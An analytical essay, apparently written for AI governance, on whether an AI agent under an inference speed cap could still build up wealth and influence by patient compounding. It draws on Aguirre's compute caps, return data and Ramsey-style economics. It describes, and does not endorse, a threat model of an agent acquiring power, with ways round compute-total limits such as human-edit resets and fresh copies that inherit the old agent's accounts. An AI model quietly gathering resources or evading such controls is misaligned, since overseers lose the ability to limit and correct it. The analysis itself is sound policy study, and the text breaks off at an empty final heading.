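# Patient, slow AI agents and the compounding growth of resources and influence

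## What is a slowed AI agent, and what would a speed limit leave untouched?

Some proposals for governing artificial intelligence would limit how fast an AI system may compute, because people can more easily watch, understand and correct a machine that does not think thousands of times faster than they do. But people often gain power slowly. Fortunes grow through reinvested returns, and a supplier can take decades to become indispensable. *A rogue superintelligence could wait decades before striking*, by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, describes an AI far more intelligent than any human that gradually gathers resources and trust until people depend on it for infrastructure, security and economic decisions. A more modest system running under a speed limit might manage something similar if it were patient enough.

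*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines an AI agent as a system that can make plans to achieve goals, adapt during tasks with many steps and uncertain outcomes, and act on its surroundings with little or no human oversight. An agent might create files, buy things on the web or hand work to other agents. Developers first train the agent's underlying model by adjusting its billions of internal numbers until it performs well. Running the trained model is called inference, and every answer or plan the agent produces comes from inference. Computation for training and inference is usually measured in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations, and its speed in FLOP/s, or operations per second. A slowed agent is an AI agent with a limit on its FLOP/s.

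Growth compounds when each period's gain is added to the total and produces further gains. A sum of $1,000 growing at 10% a year becomes $1,100 after one year and $1,210 after two, because the second year's gain includes 10% of the first year's. An agent's discount factor is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much it values a reward one period later compared with the same reward now. A patient agent has a discount factor close to 1. With a yearly factor of 0.99, a reward ten years away keeps about 90% of its value, while with a factor of 0.5 it keeps about 0.1%.

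### Aguirre's two caps

Most rules about computation apply to training. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) reviewed the thresholds in the EU AI Act, a since-revoked US executive order and the emerging British regime, and found that none of them imposes obligations on inference. The FLOP limits in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Summary* of its draft treaty against superintelligence also apply to training, and would ban any run above 10^24 FLOP.

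In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), the physicist Anthony Aguirre wants to cap inference as well. He argues that governments should stop companies from building AI that combines autonomy, generality and the capability of top human experts, and above all from building superintelligence. In the essay's eighth chapter, *How to not build AGI*, he proposes two hard limits, 10^27 FLOP on the total computation going into any AI output and 10^20 FLOP/s on the rate of computation. Both are starting values that governments could adjust. By his rough conversion, 1,000 Nvidia H100 chips supply 10^18 FLOP/s, so the rate cap corresponds to about 100,000 of them.

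The caps are meant to keep AI from becoming too powerful and from operating too quickly. Aguirre asks the reader to imagine being the chief executive of a company where everyone else works a hundred times as fast. His larger fear is a runaway, in which AI systems improve AI systems in ever shorter cycles. In one stage of that process, groups of AI systems work out better ways to organise themselves. He expects this stage to take hours to weeks and says the inference rate limits it, so capping that rate is a sensible way to slow it.

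Aguirre would enforce the limits partly in hardware, since AI chips can carry security features like those that lock a stolen phone. He lists a speed limit and metered inference as separate functions. Under the speed limit, a model cannot run faster than a set rate, for instance because its chips can connect only to an approved list of other chips. Under metering, a supervising body licenses a fixed amount of computation, and the user needs permission for more when it runs out. The difference matters a great deal for a patient agent, because a speed limit alone would let it keep running indefinitely.

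Aguirre combines the caps with strict legal liability and a licensing system. He calls the caps a blunt tool, unlikely to prevent socially disruptive AI unless they are quite low. He also expects any highly competent agent to want power and resources. The argument from patience therefore applies much less to his whole plan than to the speed limit alone.

### Three ways to be slow

"Slow" could mean that each step takes a long time, as when a person needs two minutes to read a page. It could mean low total throughput, with the whole system performing few operations per second. Or it could mean few actions per day in the outside world, such as orders, emails and trades. A system can easily be slow in one of these senses but not in another. A thousand copies of a model can have high total throughput even if each takes its steps very slowly. A system running on an entire data centre will still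 act rarely if a person has to approve every purchase.

Aguirre's rate cap limits how much computation a system can do per second. He puts the original GPT-4 at about 560 trillion operations per token (a token is a word or part of one), so a system at the cap could produce about 180,000 GPT-4 tokens per second. He estimates that about seven tokens per second would keep pace with human thought. The system would presumably divide its tokens among many parallel streams, but the cap does not slow any single stream or set a limit on the number of actions.

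AI companies already treat these quantities separately. Ansari reports that OpenAI sets separate limits on its customers' requests per minute, requests per day, tokens per minute and tokens per day. The token limits restrict throughput. The daily request limit is closer to a limit on actions, but only loosely, because one request may lead to several actions or none. Approval gates restrict actions directly by making an agent wait for permission before it uses a tool.

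For an agent that wants to accumulate things, the pace of action may matter most. In *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, Luuk (2026) simulated agents that make discoveries by testing one hypothesis after another. The more intelligent agents chose better hypotheses, but every test took the same time for all agents. In a digital setting, an agent that always chose the best available hypothesis finished in 9.4 time units. In a physical setting, where Luuk made each test 100 times longer, the same agent needed 902. Most of that gap reflects the assumption about test length, so the simulation illustrates the point rather than measuring it. The point also applies to commerce, where an agent running a shop must wait for deliveries and one lending money must wait for repayment, however fast it thinks. Where waits like these set the pace,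 a limit on FLOP/s hardly slows an agent down.

Delaying action had more effect in the same simulations. When Luuk changed the digital setting to include ten steps that required slow authorisation, a highly intelligent agent's lead over an ordinary one fell from 8.6 times to 2.8 times. Luuk concluded that regulators should prioritise limits on what agents may do and what they can find out over limits on how intelligent they are.

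### A capped agent beside a human brain

A system capped at 10^20 FLOP/s need not be slower than a person. For *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts and compared several methods of estimation. He thought it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough to perform tasks as well as the brain does, given the right software. He found estimates from 10^13 to 10^17 plausible and gave less than a 10% chance to a requirement above 10^21. The cap is 100,000 times his central figure and 1,000 times the top of his plausible range, so a capped system would have less computation than a brain only in the tail of his distribution. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) cites a range of 10^15 to 10^17 and warns that the question has no canonical answer.

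The work an AI system can do depends on more than raw computation. Carlsmith stresses that a machine also needs enough memory, and software that may be very hard to create. Present software can be wasteful. Aguirre estimated that o3, an OpenAI reasoning model that was new when he wrote, spent 10^21 to 10^22 FLOP on each puzzle in a test called ARC-AGI. A competent person solves one in perhaps 10 to 100 seconds, so o3 would have needed about 10^20 FLOP/s, the entire cap, to match human speed. This is the comparison least favorable to AI in his essay.

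*GATE* (2025), an economic model of automation, offers a figure in between. It starts from Carlsmith's 10^15 FLOP/s, or about 3 × 10^22 FLOP a year, and raises this to 10^24 a year for the hardest human tasks, on the grounds that the brain is unusually efficient. A system at the cap performs about 3.2 × 10^27 FLOP a year, enough to match about 3,200 people doing such tasks. *GATE* allows a factor of 100 either way, so the number could be anywhere from 32 to 320,000. Across this range, the "slowed" agent is slow compared with an uncapped AI, but it resembles a company more than a single slow worker. A regulator could choose a far lower cap.

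### Rate, total and the 116 days

A lower cap would still limit only the rate of computation, so the total could grow without limit over time. The table shows the total computation from running continuously at three speeds, and how long each speed takes to reach 10^27 FLOP, Aguirre's limit on the total.

| Speed | Work done in a year | Time to reach 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 10^20 FLOP/s (the cap) | 3.2 × 10^27 FLOP | 116 days |
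| 10^18 FLOP/s | 3.2 × 10^25 FLOP | 32 years |
| 10^15 FLOP/s (Carlsmith's brain figure) | 3.2 × 10^22 FLOP | 32,000 years |

Whether the limit on the total closes the gap depends on what counts towards it. In an appendix, Aguirre defines the "compute causal graph" of an output as all the digital computations whose results could have changed that output. The graph includes the model's training and any earlier AI output that went into the input, traced back to the point where a human made a significant change to the input. "Output Compute" is the sum over that graph. An agent that works from its own notes therefore keeps adding to its total, because each day's plan depends on the day before. If it works at the full rate and no human makes such a change, the work alone reaches 10^27 FLOP after about 116 days. Training also counts towards the limit, so an agent whose model took 10^26 FLOP to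 train would have about 104 days.

The chapter that proposes the caps supports this reading, since it limits the total computation going into any output. The appendices on implementation do not, because there Aguirre applies the 10^27 figure to training and the 10^20 figure to inference, so an agent could run at the permitted rate forever. The stricter reading is more interesting because it would cover a long, autonomous project in which an AI builds on its own results with no person contributing anything of substance.

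The rule has two weaknesses as a defence against accumulation. First, Aguirre does not say how large a change must be to count as significant for the human cut-off, and an agent in business deals with people all day. If a manager's rewritten plan resets the tally, an agent with a cooperative manager need never reach the limit. Second, as the table shows, a slower agent takes longer to reach the limit, and one that runs at Carlsmith's figure for the brain would not reach it in any period that matters.

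Even a strict regulator who halted the chain on day 116 would have stopped only its outputs. The tally counts FLOP, so it doesn't cover money in a bank account. If the agent had bought bonds, they would go on paying interest without any inference. A company it had founded would still have its staff and contracts, and people who had come to rely on the agent would still want it back. Someone could then start a fresh copy from clean instructions, with a tally back near the training figure, and give it access to the same accounts. Nobody could keep a tally that passed the old count to any new agent reading the balance, on the grounds that the balance is a digital record shaped by the old computation, because the same would apply to any market price that trading programs had helped to set. Taking away what an agent has gained would require a different kind of rule, about who may own and control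 things.

### The argument in premises

The case for patient accumulation can now be set out in steps.

1. A limit on FLOP/s restricts how much an agent computes each second and leaves it free to keep working for years.
2. Under that limit the agent can still earn more than it costs to run. How much more depends on how far its income depends on quick thinking.
3. Some of what it earns compounds. Money does so most plainly, and infrastructure, allies and knowledge may do so as well.
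4. The agent has long-term goals and is patient, so it reinvests when it could spend. It need not value wealth for its own sake, since resources help with almost any goal. Wanting something because it helps to reach other goals is called having an instrumental goal.
5. The agent keeps its gains. For long enough, nobody shuts it down, alters it, replaces it or strips it of its assets.
6. Resources on a sufficient scale bring influence, the ability to change what people and institutions do through persuasion, dependence, payment or position.
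7. Therefore a slowed agent could, over years, come to hold the kind of power that the speed limit was meant to keep from it.

The first premise is arithmetic, at least where nothing limits the total. The others are claims about markets, motives and institutions, and any of them could be false. One main objection is that faster rivals' resources compound too, so a slow agent may grow richer every year while its share of the world's resources shrinks towards zero. The other, against the fifth premise, is that people have years to notice and stop an agent that needs years to become powerful.

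## How much does slow thinking hold back the growth of money?

An agent can get money by working or by owning things that pay, and a speed limit mainly reduces income from work. *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025), a study of labour markets for AI agents, lists speed among the main differences between agents and human workers, because a fast agent completes more jobs in the same time. If an agent charges by the job, a tenfold slowdown should cut its income to roughly a tenth. But a share in a company pays the same dividend to a slow owner as to a fast one. How much income the agent loses by being slow therefore depends on how soon it can rely on what it owns instead of on work.

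### Saving on a tenth of the income

Suppose an agent saves the same sum, s, at the end of every year and earns a yearly return, r, on everything it has saved. After t years the first saving has grown for t − 1 years, the second for t − 2, and the last has not grown at all. Together they come to

s × ((1 + r)^t − 1) / r

An agent that saves $10,000 a year at a 7% return has about $945,000 after 30 years, of which $300,000 is savings and the rest is returns. An agent that earns and saves a tenth as much reaches the same sum in about 62 years, roughly twice as long.

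To see why, solve the formula for the time it takes to reach a target W:

t = ln(1 + rW/s) / ln(1 + r)

where ln is the natural logarithm. Once returns are much larger than new savings, the slow agent's fortune follows the same curve as the fast agent's at a tenth of the height. Money growing at 7% multiplies tenfold in 34 years, so the slow agent ends up about 34 years behind and stays there. The fast agent reaches $10 million after 63 years and the slow one after 97. A hundredfold slowdown costs about two such delays, which puts the $945,000 mark at 96 years.

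Slow thinking is a much greater handicap in the early years. The fast agent has its first $10,000 after one year, while the slow one needs nearly eight because it has little money yet to earn returns on. If the return were zero, the slow agent would take ten times as long as the fast one to reach any target.

### Seed capital and running costs

An agent that starts with seed capital K has, after t years,

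K(1 + r)^t + s × ((1 + r)^t − 1) / r

Here s is income from work minus running costs, and it can be negative.

Seed capital can exactly offset a lack of speed. The slow agent in the example saves $9,000 a year less than the fast one. At 7%, a fund of $128,571 earns $9,000 a year. If the slow agent starts with that much and the fast one starts with nothing, the slow agent stays $128,571 ahead forever.

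Ownership may come to matter even more. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) models an economy in which capital's share of income tends towards 100% in the long run, so people's incomes depend only on how much capital they own. A fast agent without property would gain little from its speed in such an economy. Capital's share of world income is still far below that level, though it rose from 39% in 1980 to 47% in 2025, according to the World Inequality Report's *Regional Wealth Inequality* chapter.

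Running costs can badly hurt a slow agent if they do not fall with its speed. Suppose an agent earns $30,000 a year, spends $15,000 on computing and pays $5,000 for accounting, licences and data storage. It saves $10,000 a year. After a tenfold slowdown, it earns $3,000 and spends $1,500 on computing but still owes the $5,000, so it loses $3,500 a year. At a 7% return, $50,000 yields $3,500 a year, so the agent needs more than $50,000 of seed capital to survive. With $40,000, it runs out of money after about 24 years. With $60,000, it has about $126,000 after 30 years.

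University endowments show how much regular spending can reduce the growth from a good return. In Cambridge Associates' *Fiscal Year 2025 College and University Investment Pool Returns*, the median endowment earned 8.7% a year over ten years. Inflation averaged 3.2% and spending 4.7%, so $100 grew to $108 in purchasing power, compared with about $168 if nothing had been spent. Endowments also receive gifts. The 657 institutions in the latest NACUBO-Commonfund survey withdrew $33.4 billion in a year and received nearly $14 billion from donors.

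An agent's money could grow faster than an endowment's. An endowment exists to spend, and it spends more as it grows, but an agent's accounting and computing costs need not rise with its wealth. If those costs stay the same, they hardly slow the growth of a large fund.

### What owners have earned

The 7% in these examples is close to what risky assets have historically returned. Jordà, Knoll and colleagues (2017), in *The Rate of Return on Everything, 1870–2015*, collected returns for 16 advanced economies. Shares and housing each earned about 7% a year after inflation, while government bonds and short-term bills earned 1% to 3% in most countries in peacetime. These are returns on a whole country's holdings of each asset, so earning them required no skill at picking individual investments.

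Dimson, Marsh and Staunton (2026), in *Global Investment Returns Yearbook 2026*, give similar figures for the United States from 1900 to 2025: 6.6% a year for shares, 1.6% for bonds and 0.5% for bills, all after inflation. A dollar invested in American shares in 1900 grew to $3,296 over that period, adjusted for inflation.

The American record overstates the return that investors could have counted on from shares, though, because nobody in 1900 could be sure of picking the country that would do so well. Before inflation, American shares returned 9.8% a year, developed markets as a group 8.5% and emerging markets 6.9%. After American inflation, developed markets returned about 5.4% a year and emerging markets about 3.9%.

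Investment Officer, a trade publication, lists total losses for shareholders in Russia in 1917 and 2022 and in China in 1949, and for holders of German bonds in the hyperinflation of 1922 and 1923. Dimson and colleagues found that shares and bonds have each lost more than 70% of their real value several times. At 6.6% a year, a fund needs about 19 years to recover from a 70% loss. Smaller swings also slow compounding. A fund that gains 50% one year and loses 30% the next has an average annual return of 10%, but it is only 5% larger after the two years.

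Future returns may well be lower. The *Yearbook* projects 4.2% a year after inflation for global shares over the lives of today's children, Investment Officer reported. At that rate, a tenfold cut in savings would take about 56 years to make up, compared with 34 at 7%. AI could push returns up, though. In the model in *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026), AI raises returns by increasing demand for capital, while longer lives lower them by leading people to save more. Longer lives have the larger effect on most of the model's economic totals.

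### One per cent of the world's wealth

A fortune of $945,000 buys very little influence. For an agent that wants power on a world scale, 1% of all wealth is a more informative target, and it rises as everyone else's wealth grows.

Take $1 million growing at 7% in a world whose wealth of $500 trillion grows at 3%. One per cent of the total is $5 trillion, so the agent's share of the world has to grow five-million-fold. Each year its wealth grows by a factor of 1.07 and the world's by 1.03, which raises its share by only 3.9%. The wait is

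ln(5,000,000) / ln(1.07 / 1.03) ≈ 405 years

If the agent's wealth instead grew about 34% a year, its share of the world's wealth would grow 30% a year, and the wait would be about 59 years.

Current estimates make the task harder. UBS's *Global Wealth Report 2026* puts personal wealth at about $518 trillion in 56 markets that hold over 92% of the world's total, which implies a world total of at most about $560 trillion. This correction adds only a few years. The growth rate matters much more. UBS reports that wealth grew 10.8% in 2025, but a weak dollar inflated that figure, and growth in the two previous years was 4.6% and 4.2%. The World Inequality Report gives an average of about 4.3% a year from 1995 to 2025.

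The table uses $560 trillion and 4.3%. Its third column shows how far a tenfold cut in savings eventually sets an agent back, and its fourth shows how long $1 million takes to become 1% of world wealth.

| Investment | Yearly return after inflation | Delay from a tenfold cut in savings | Wait for 1% of world wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Treasury bills | 0.5% | 462 years | never |
| US government bonds | 1.6% | 145 years | never |
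| Global shares, as projected | 4.2% | 56 years | never |
| US shares, 1900–2025 | 6.6% | 36 years | 712 years |
| Shares or housing, 16 countries | 7% | 34 years | 608 years |
| A fund with no limit on its size | 40% | 7 years | 53 years |

The "never" for global shares is a little unfair because it compares a forecast of low returns with a period of unusually fast wealth growth. World wealth rose from about four times world income in 1995 to more than six times in 2025, and it cannot outgrow income forever. Jordà and colleagues found that the return on wealth has recently exceeded economic growth by 3 to 4 percentage points. If world wealth grew only as fast as the economy, a fund earning 6.6% would need about 400 to 550 years.

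Even so, a human family with an index fund and no expenses would face the same wait. At ordinary returns, the project already takes centuries, and slow thinking adds decades. A patient agent that hopes to matter within a human lifetime needs higher returns, and how much slow thinking holds it back depends largely on whether earning them requires speed.

### What would shorten the wait

Starting with more money shortens the wait, even for a slow agent. But the wait depends on the logarithm of the starting capital, so even enormous sums shorten it less than one might expect. At 6.6%, an agent that starts with $1 billion needs about 396 years to reach 1% of world wealth, and one that starts with $100 billion needs about 185. UBS counts only 19 people in the world with more than $100 billion.

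Large fortunes may also earn higher returns. In *Heterogeneity and Persistence in Returns to Wealth* (2020), Fagereng, Guiso and colleagues studied 12 years of Norwegian tax records and found that returns rise with wealth. Returns also differ widely between people, even within narrow asset classes. Institutional Investor reported that the largest American endowments averaged 8.5% a year over 25 years and the smallest 4.5%. Over that period, a dollar grows to $7.69 at the higher rate and $3.01 at the lower. The advantage is not dependable, however, since the smallest endowments did better in both 2023 and 2024.

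Statistics on the rich as a group exaggerate the effect. Using the UBS data, Fortune (2026) reported that the total wealth of people with $5 million to $100 million has grown by 8.7% a year after inflation since 2000, more than double the rate for smaller millionaires. The World Inequality Report's *Global Economic Inequality* chapter gives 8% a year for billionaires since the 1990s. These totals also rise when new people join the group. In the latest UBS count, the combined wealth of Hungary's billionaires more than doubled as their number rose from four to eight.

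Unusual skill shortens the wait far more. The best-known example is Medallion, a fund run by the American firm Renaissance Technologies, which searches market data for patterns that predict prices. Medallion made almost 40% a year after fees from 1988 to 2023, according to *The 'Quant King' who shook the world of hedge funds* (Oster and Burton, 2024). Its first two years were mixed, and the high returns began in 1990, after it switched entirely to short-term trading.

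This kind of skill does seem to need speed. Bloomberg reported in 2007 that Medallion, which replaced its holdings dozens of times a year, had returned 38.5% a year from the end of 1989 through 2006. A newer fund from the same firm, which held its shares for months or longer, had returned 12.8% a year in its first two years or so, though that record was too short to separate skill from a good market. In 2020 Medallion gained 76% while the firm's public funds had double-digit losses.

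Some slower strategies have beaten the market too. Dimson and colleagues found that momentum, the strategy of favouring shares that have recently done well, has earned a premium of 7.7% a year in the United States since 1900. An agent could follow it by trading only occasionally. But premiums from strategies of this kind were negative in 22% of the decades they examined in the United States and Britain, so an agent that relied on one would need to be willing to keep using it through decades when it didn't pay off.

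The fast strategy had little room to grow. Renaissance's founder, Jim Simons, believed its methods would stop working if Medallion became too large, so he returned the profits every year and kept the fund to around $10 billion. Morningstar's *Medallion Fund Is Like No Other* (2020) gives the same explanation but puts the fund's size at $3.5 billion. Other hedge funds sometimes return money too, because a larger fund can't invest all its money as profitably. Fortune (2023) reported that Citadel planned to return about $7 billion to its clients after its assets reached $63 billion. Renaissance's slower fund, by contrast, could in theory have managed $100 billion.

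A ceiling of this kind greatly slows the growth of a fortune. At 40% a year, an agent turns $1 million into $10 billion in about 27 years. If the strategy can't absorb more than that, the agent must put its yearly profit of $4 billion into ordinary investments. The profit then works like a fixed salary, so the savings formula applies again, with s at $4 billion. If the agent invests this money in shares returning 6.6%, and the ceiling stays at $10 billion, it reaches 1% of world wealth after nearly 290 years in all, compared with 53 years without the ceiling.

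Borrowing raises the growth rate without any special skill. Suppose the agent borrows a dollar at 1.6% for each dollar of its own and puts both into shares that return 6.6%. Its own money then grows at 11.6%, and the wait for 1% of world wealth falls from 712 years to about 230. This estimate is optimistic because 1.6% is the return on US government bonds, and an agent would have to pay its lenders more. It also leaves out the risk that the agent would lose all its money if shares halved, and they have fallen further than that. A slow borrower could manage a long loan with fixed payments, but not one that the lender can call in within hours when prices fall.

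The remaining route is to manage other people's money. A manager who charges 1% a year on $100 million collects $1 million, which would double the example's seed capital in the first year. Medallion eventually charged its clients 5% of assets and 44% of profits, and Simons removed the last outside investors in 2005, when the insiders no longer needed their money. A slow agent could manage a large fund if it held assets for years. To win clients, it would need a track record and their trust, both of which take time to build however fast the agent thinks.

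Managing other people's wealth also gives an agent control long before accumulating its own could. UBS manages $6.9 trillion, equal to about 1.2% of the world's personal wealth, a share that the patient owner of $1 million would need centuries to acquire. But UBS has had more than 160 years to reach that size, and its clients can take their money elsewhere.

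## Does the most patient owner end up with everything?

At ordinary returns, an owner who starts with $1 million needs centuries to acquire even 1% of the world's wealth. An old result in economics suggests that the same owner might eventually acquire all of it. Under certain assumptions, the most patient household in an economy ends up owning all the capital, no matter how little it earns or started with. The result doesn't depend on how fast the owner thinks, so it is very encouraging for a slow agent. But human savers have never satisfied its assumptions for long.

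### Ramsey's two classes

The result began as a conjecture in Frank Ramsey's *A Mathematical Theory of Saving* (1928). Ramsey imagined families that live forever, each discounting future satisfaction at its own fixed rate. A family whose discount rate is below the interest rate saves, grows richer and spends more every year until it reaches what Ramsey called bliss, the point where more income would add nothing to its satisfaction. A family whose discount rate is above the interest rate spends its capital and borrows until it can barely stay alive. Ramsey concluded that, once the economy came to rest, every family would belong to one of two groups, the thrifty, who enjoy bliss, or the improvident, who live at subsistence level.

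Becker (1980), in *On the Long-Run Steady State in a Simple Dynamic Model of Equilibrium*, formalized the idea in a model where households can't borrow. He proved that this economy has exactly one steady state, in which the most patient household owns all the capital and everyone else lives on wages.

This left open whether an economy that started elsewhere would ever get there. Mitra and Sorger (2013), in *On Ramsey's conjecture*, proved that it would if time is continuous, as in Ramsey's own version. Every such economy reaches a date after which the most patient household owns everything. Hayashi (2020) notes that this happens regardless of what the households earn or how much capital they started with.

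### Why only one saver remains

The reasoning turns on one inequality. Suppose capital earns a yearly return r after wear and tear, so that a dollar saved becomes 1 + r dollars a year later. Economists call 1 + r the gross return. To a household with discount factor β, that future money is worth β(1 + r) today, so the household gains by saving if

β(1 + r) > 1

If the product is below 1, the household gains by spending what it has. *Heterogeneous time preference and the distribution of wealth* (Andolfatto and Redekop, 1998) uses a condition like this to divide people into accumulators and "decumulators".

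A household with a discount factor of 0.95 saves only if capital pays more than 5.3%. The threshold is 3.1% for a discount factor of 0.97 and 1.0% for 0.99. If three such households share an economy where capital is scarce and pays 7%, all three will save. Their saving adds machines and buildings while the number of workers stays the same, so each addition is less useful than the last and the return falls. Once it drops below 5.3%, the least patient household starts to spend its capital. The other two keep saving until the return reaches 3.1%, when the middle household starts to spend too. The most patient household then saves alone until the return falls to 1.0%.

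The economy can settle only at a return of 1.0%. At a higher return the most patient household would keep adding capital, and at a lower one even that household would run down its capital. At 1.0%, β(1 + r) is exactly 1 for the most patient household, whose discount factor β is 0.99, and less than 1 for everyone else, so nobody else has a reason to hold on to any capital.

In Becker's model, the most patient owner's income is modest for someone who owns everything, because capital now returns only 1.0% a year. The impatient lose their property but do not become destitute. They still earn wages, which are higher than before because they work with more machines.

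These theorems don't specify how long the process takes, but a rough calculation for a special case shows that it can take centuries. If a household's satisfaction rises with the logarithm of its spending, it spends a fraction 1 − β of its wealth each year, where β is its discount factor, and keeps the rest. Ignoring wages, if two such households earn the same return, the ratio of their wealth changes each year by the ratio of their discount factors. The wealth of a household with a discount factor of 0.99 therefore grows about 2.1% a year relative to that of a household at 0.97. The more patient household would need about 340 years to catch up if the other started a thousand times richer. If it started with $1 million and everyone else in the world were at 0.97, it would need about 760 years to own 1% of the world's $560 trillion.

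### When others keep some capital

Mitra and Sorger's proof assumes a fixed number of households that live forever and cannot borrow. Each has a constant discount rate, one is more patient than all the others, and all correctly foresee future wages and returns. They all earn the same return on capital, which falls towards zero as capital accumulates. There are no taxes, wars or thefts, and no household considers its own effect on prices.

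The assumption about prices becomes less plausible once one household owns nearly all the capital, because that household would almost certainly notice that its own saving was lowering its return. It would then have a reason to stop saving earlier, and the higher return might lead others to start saving again.

The answer can also depend on how a model treats time. In many economic models, households make decisions once per period, such as once a year, instead of continuously. Becker, Dubey and Mitra (2014), in *On Ramsey equilibrium*, constructed a model of this kind in which the most patient household runs out of capital again and again, forever. The most patient household still ends up with everything in such models if total income from capital always rises with the amount of capital, so these cycles can arise only where adding capital may reduce that income.

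Population growth is a more practical exception. Bouché and Pakhnin (2025), in *Heterogeneous Patience, Population Growth, and Wealth Accumulation*, model an economy that new people keep entering with no wealth. They found that it can settle into a state where only the most patient own capital, as Ramsey's conjecture predicts, or one where less patient people own some too. The second state is probably possible because a growing population needs a growing stock of capital, so the most patient must keep saving. They do so only if the return stays above their own threshold, and it may stay high enough for others to save too. Public debt, a tax on wages or a subsidy for capital can each move the economy from the first state to the second.

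Credit favours the most patient household. Becker, Borissov and Dubey (2015), in *Ramsey Equilibrium with Liberal Borrowing*, let households borrow against a set number of years of future wages. In the steady state, the most patient household owns all the capital and all the debts of the other households, which have borrowed as much as they can. The more years of wages these households can pledge, the less they have left to spend. A patient agent could therefore gain a claim on people's labour by lending to them.

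Death does the most to explain why actual wealth is spread out. In Andolfatto and Redekop's model, each person has a fixed chance d of dying each year, and an heir with a randomly drawn level of patience inherits the fortune. Accumulators save until they die, and on average their heirs are less patient. Mortality also raises the patience that saving requires, because a person who might die cares less about next year. The condition becomes

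β(1 + r)(1 − d) > 1

At a 5% return, an immortal saver needs a discount factor above 0.952. With a 2% yearly chance of death, that threshold rises to 0.972. An AI agent doesn't have to grow old or leave its money to an heir, but a chance of being shut down would affect its saving the same way a chance of death does.

### Patience and accuracy

Real owners also have to invest without knowing what will happen, and a patient owner with mistaken beliefs can lose to a less patient one who is right. The economists Lawrence Blume and David Easley studied markets in which people can bet on every possible event. In *The Market Organism* (2006), they combine patience and accuracy in one number for each trader:

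survival index = ln β − belief error

The belief error is zero for a trader whose probabilities are correct. Otherwise it is the average, weighted by the true probabilities, of the logarithm of the ratio of each event's true probability to the trader's probability for it. Any trader whose index is below the highest in the market eventually has almost nothing left to consume.

Suppose good and bad years are equally likely, but an investor thinks that 60% of years will be good. The error is

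0.5 × ln(0.5/0.6) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.4) ≈ 0.0204

This cancels the whole advantage of a discount factor of 0.99 over one of 0.97. If the investor put the share of good years at 70%, they would do no better with a discount factor of 0.99 than an accurate investor would with 0.91. Waiting doesn't help, because the losses from bad bets compound too. An AI agent's skill at forecasting therefore matters as much as its patience.

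The survival index holds only in complete markets, where people can trade on every event that might affect them, and only if the economy's total resources stay within limits or at least don't grow too quickly. Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, showed that the result can fail when markets are incomplete. Attitudes to risk may then help decide who survives, and the most accurate traders may not win. Actual markets are incomplete. For instance, nobody can buy insurance against a change in property law fifty years from now, though such a change could matter more to a patient owner than any movement in share prices.

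### Automation and the falling return

In Becker's economy, every machine the patient household adds lowers the return on all the others, so further saving earns less. In December 2025, the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued in *Capital in the 22nd Century* that full automation would remove this limit.

Trammell and Patel start from the French economist Thomas Piketty's 2013 argument that wealth tends to concentrate over the generations because the rich save more and earn higher returns. They think he was wrong about the past. A third hammer adds little when a worker has only two hands, so accumulating capital has tended to lower returns and raise wages. They cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found robust evidence, at least for the United States, that capital does not easily replace labour. Capital owners' share of income in the developed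 world has historically stayed between 20% and 40%.

If robots could do all the work without human help, each new machine could remain useful however many there already were, and nearly all income would go to the owners of capital. People without capital could no longer catch up by saving from their wages, and a family that squandered its fortune could practically never rebuild it. Trammell and Patel expect such a world to belong to people who start out richest, save the most, can commit themselves and their heirs to go on saving, and take about the right amount of risk. They define that amount by the Kelly rule, which maximises the expected logarithm of wealth.

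Trammell and Patel expect the rich to keep earning higher returns, so starting wealth matters in their account, unlike in Ramsey's theory. Some of the best investments are open only to large private investors. Private firms' share of American corporate capital has risen from 8% in 2000 to 19% today. A slow agent with $1 million could be as patient as anyone and still fall behind if it can't buy what the largest investors buy.

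Automation would not necessarily make a patient household's lead grow faster, either. In the special case above, suppose capital returns 30% a year. A household with a discount factor of 0.99 then grows 28.7% richer every year, and one with a discount factor of 0.95 grows 23.5% richer. The patient household gains 4.2% a year on the other, exactly as it would if the return were 5%. At a 30% return, though, the impatient household can keep getting richer forever while its share of the total shrinks towards zero.

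The economist Brian Albrecht doubts that returns on capital would stay high enough. In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026), he accepts that AI could increase capital's share of income, perhaps to 70% or 80%. For the share to approach 100% while labour keeps some value, capital has to grow without limit. Its return before depreciation must then always exceed depreciation plus the reward that savers demand for waiting. He puts that reward at 3% to 5% a year. Rapid progress also makes equipment obsolete sooner, and he considers a 30% yearly loss of value plausible for the most advanced AI hardware. Together these imply a return of at least 33%, and accumulation would stop if the return ever fell below that.

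This is a good objection to the claim that wages will become negligible, but a much weaker one to the claim that a patient owner will displace ordinary owners. Accumulation also stops in Becker's model, yet the most patient household still owns everything. If Albrecht is right, there will be less capital to own, and people without any will still have wages. Obsolescence also means patience is not enough. An owner who bought a data centre and waited would soon have very little, so the agent would have to keep replacing its assets and choose well each time.

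Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, accepts the arithmetic but thinks Trammell and Patel leave out the most likely winners. In *Dos Capital*, he points out that they assume people will continue to own the capital. He argues that if the law lets AI systems own property, the best returns will go to the AIs that are trying to earn them, and those AIs will end up with all the capital. He also thinks it unwise to assume that anyone's property rights will survive such a change. The same doubt applies to an AI owner that relies on courts and registries to protect its property.

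Taxes could also stop the process. Trammell and Patel favour a steeply progressive tax on capital, coordinated between countries because owners can move their investments abroad. We can roughly estimate the rate needed from the saving condition. At a 5% return, a yearly tax of 4% on the largest fortunes leaves a return of about 0.8%, which is too little for a household with a discount factor of 0.99 to keep saving. An agent with a discount factor of 0.999 would still save, but its fortune would grow so slowly that its share of the world's wealth would almost certainly fall. Albrecht objects that savers would respond to a capital tax by building less capital, which would lower wages. Even so, a government that feared a single dominant owner might accept lower wages to prevent one.

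### Owners who never have enough

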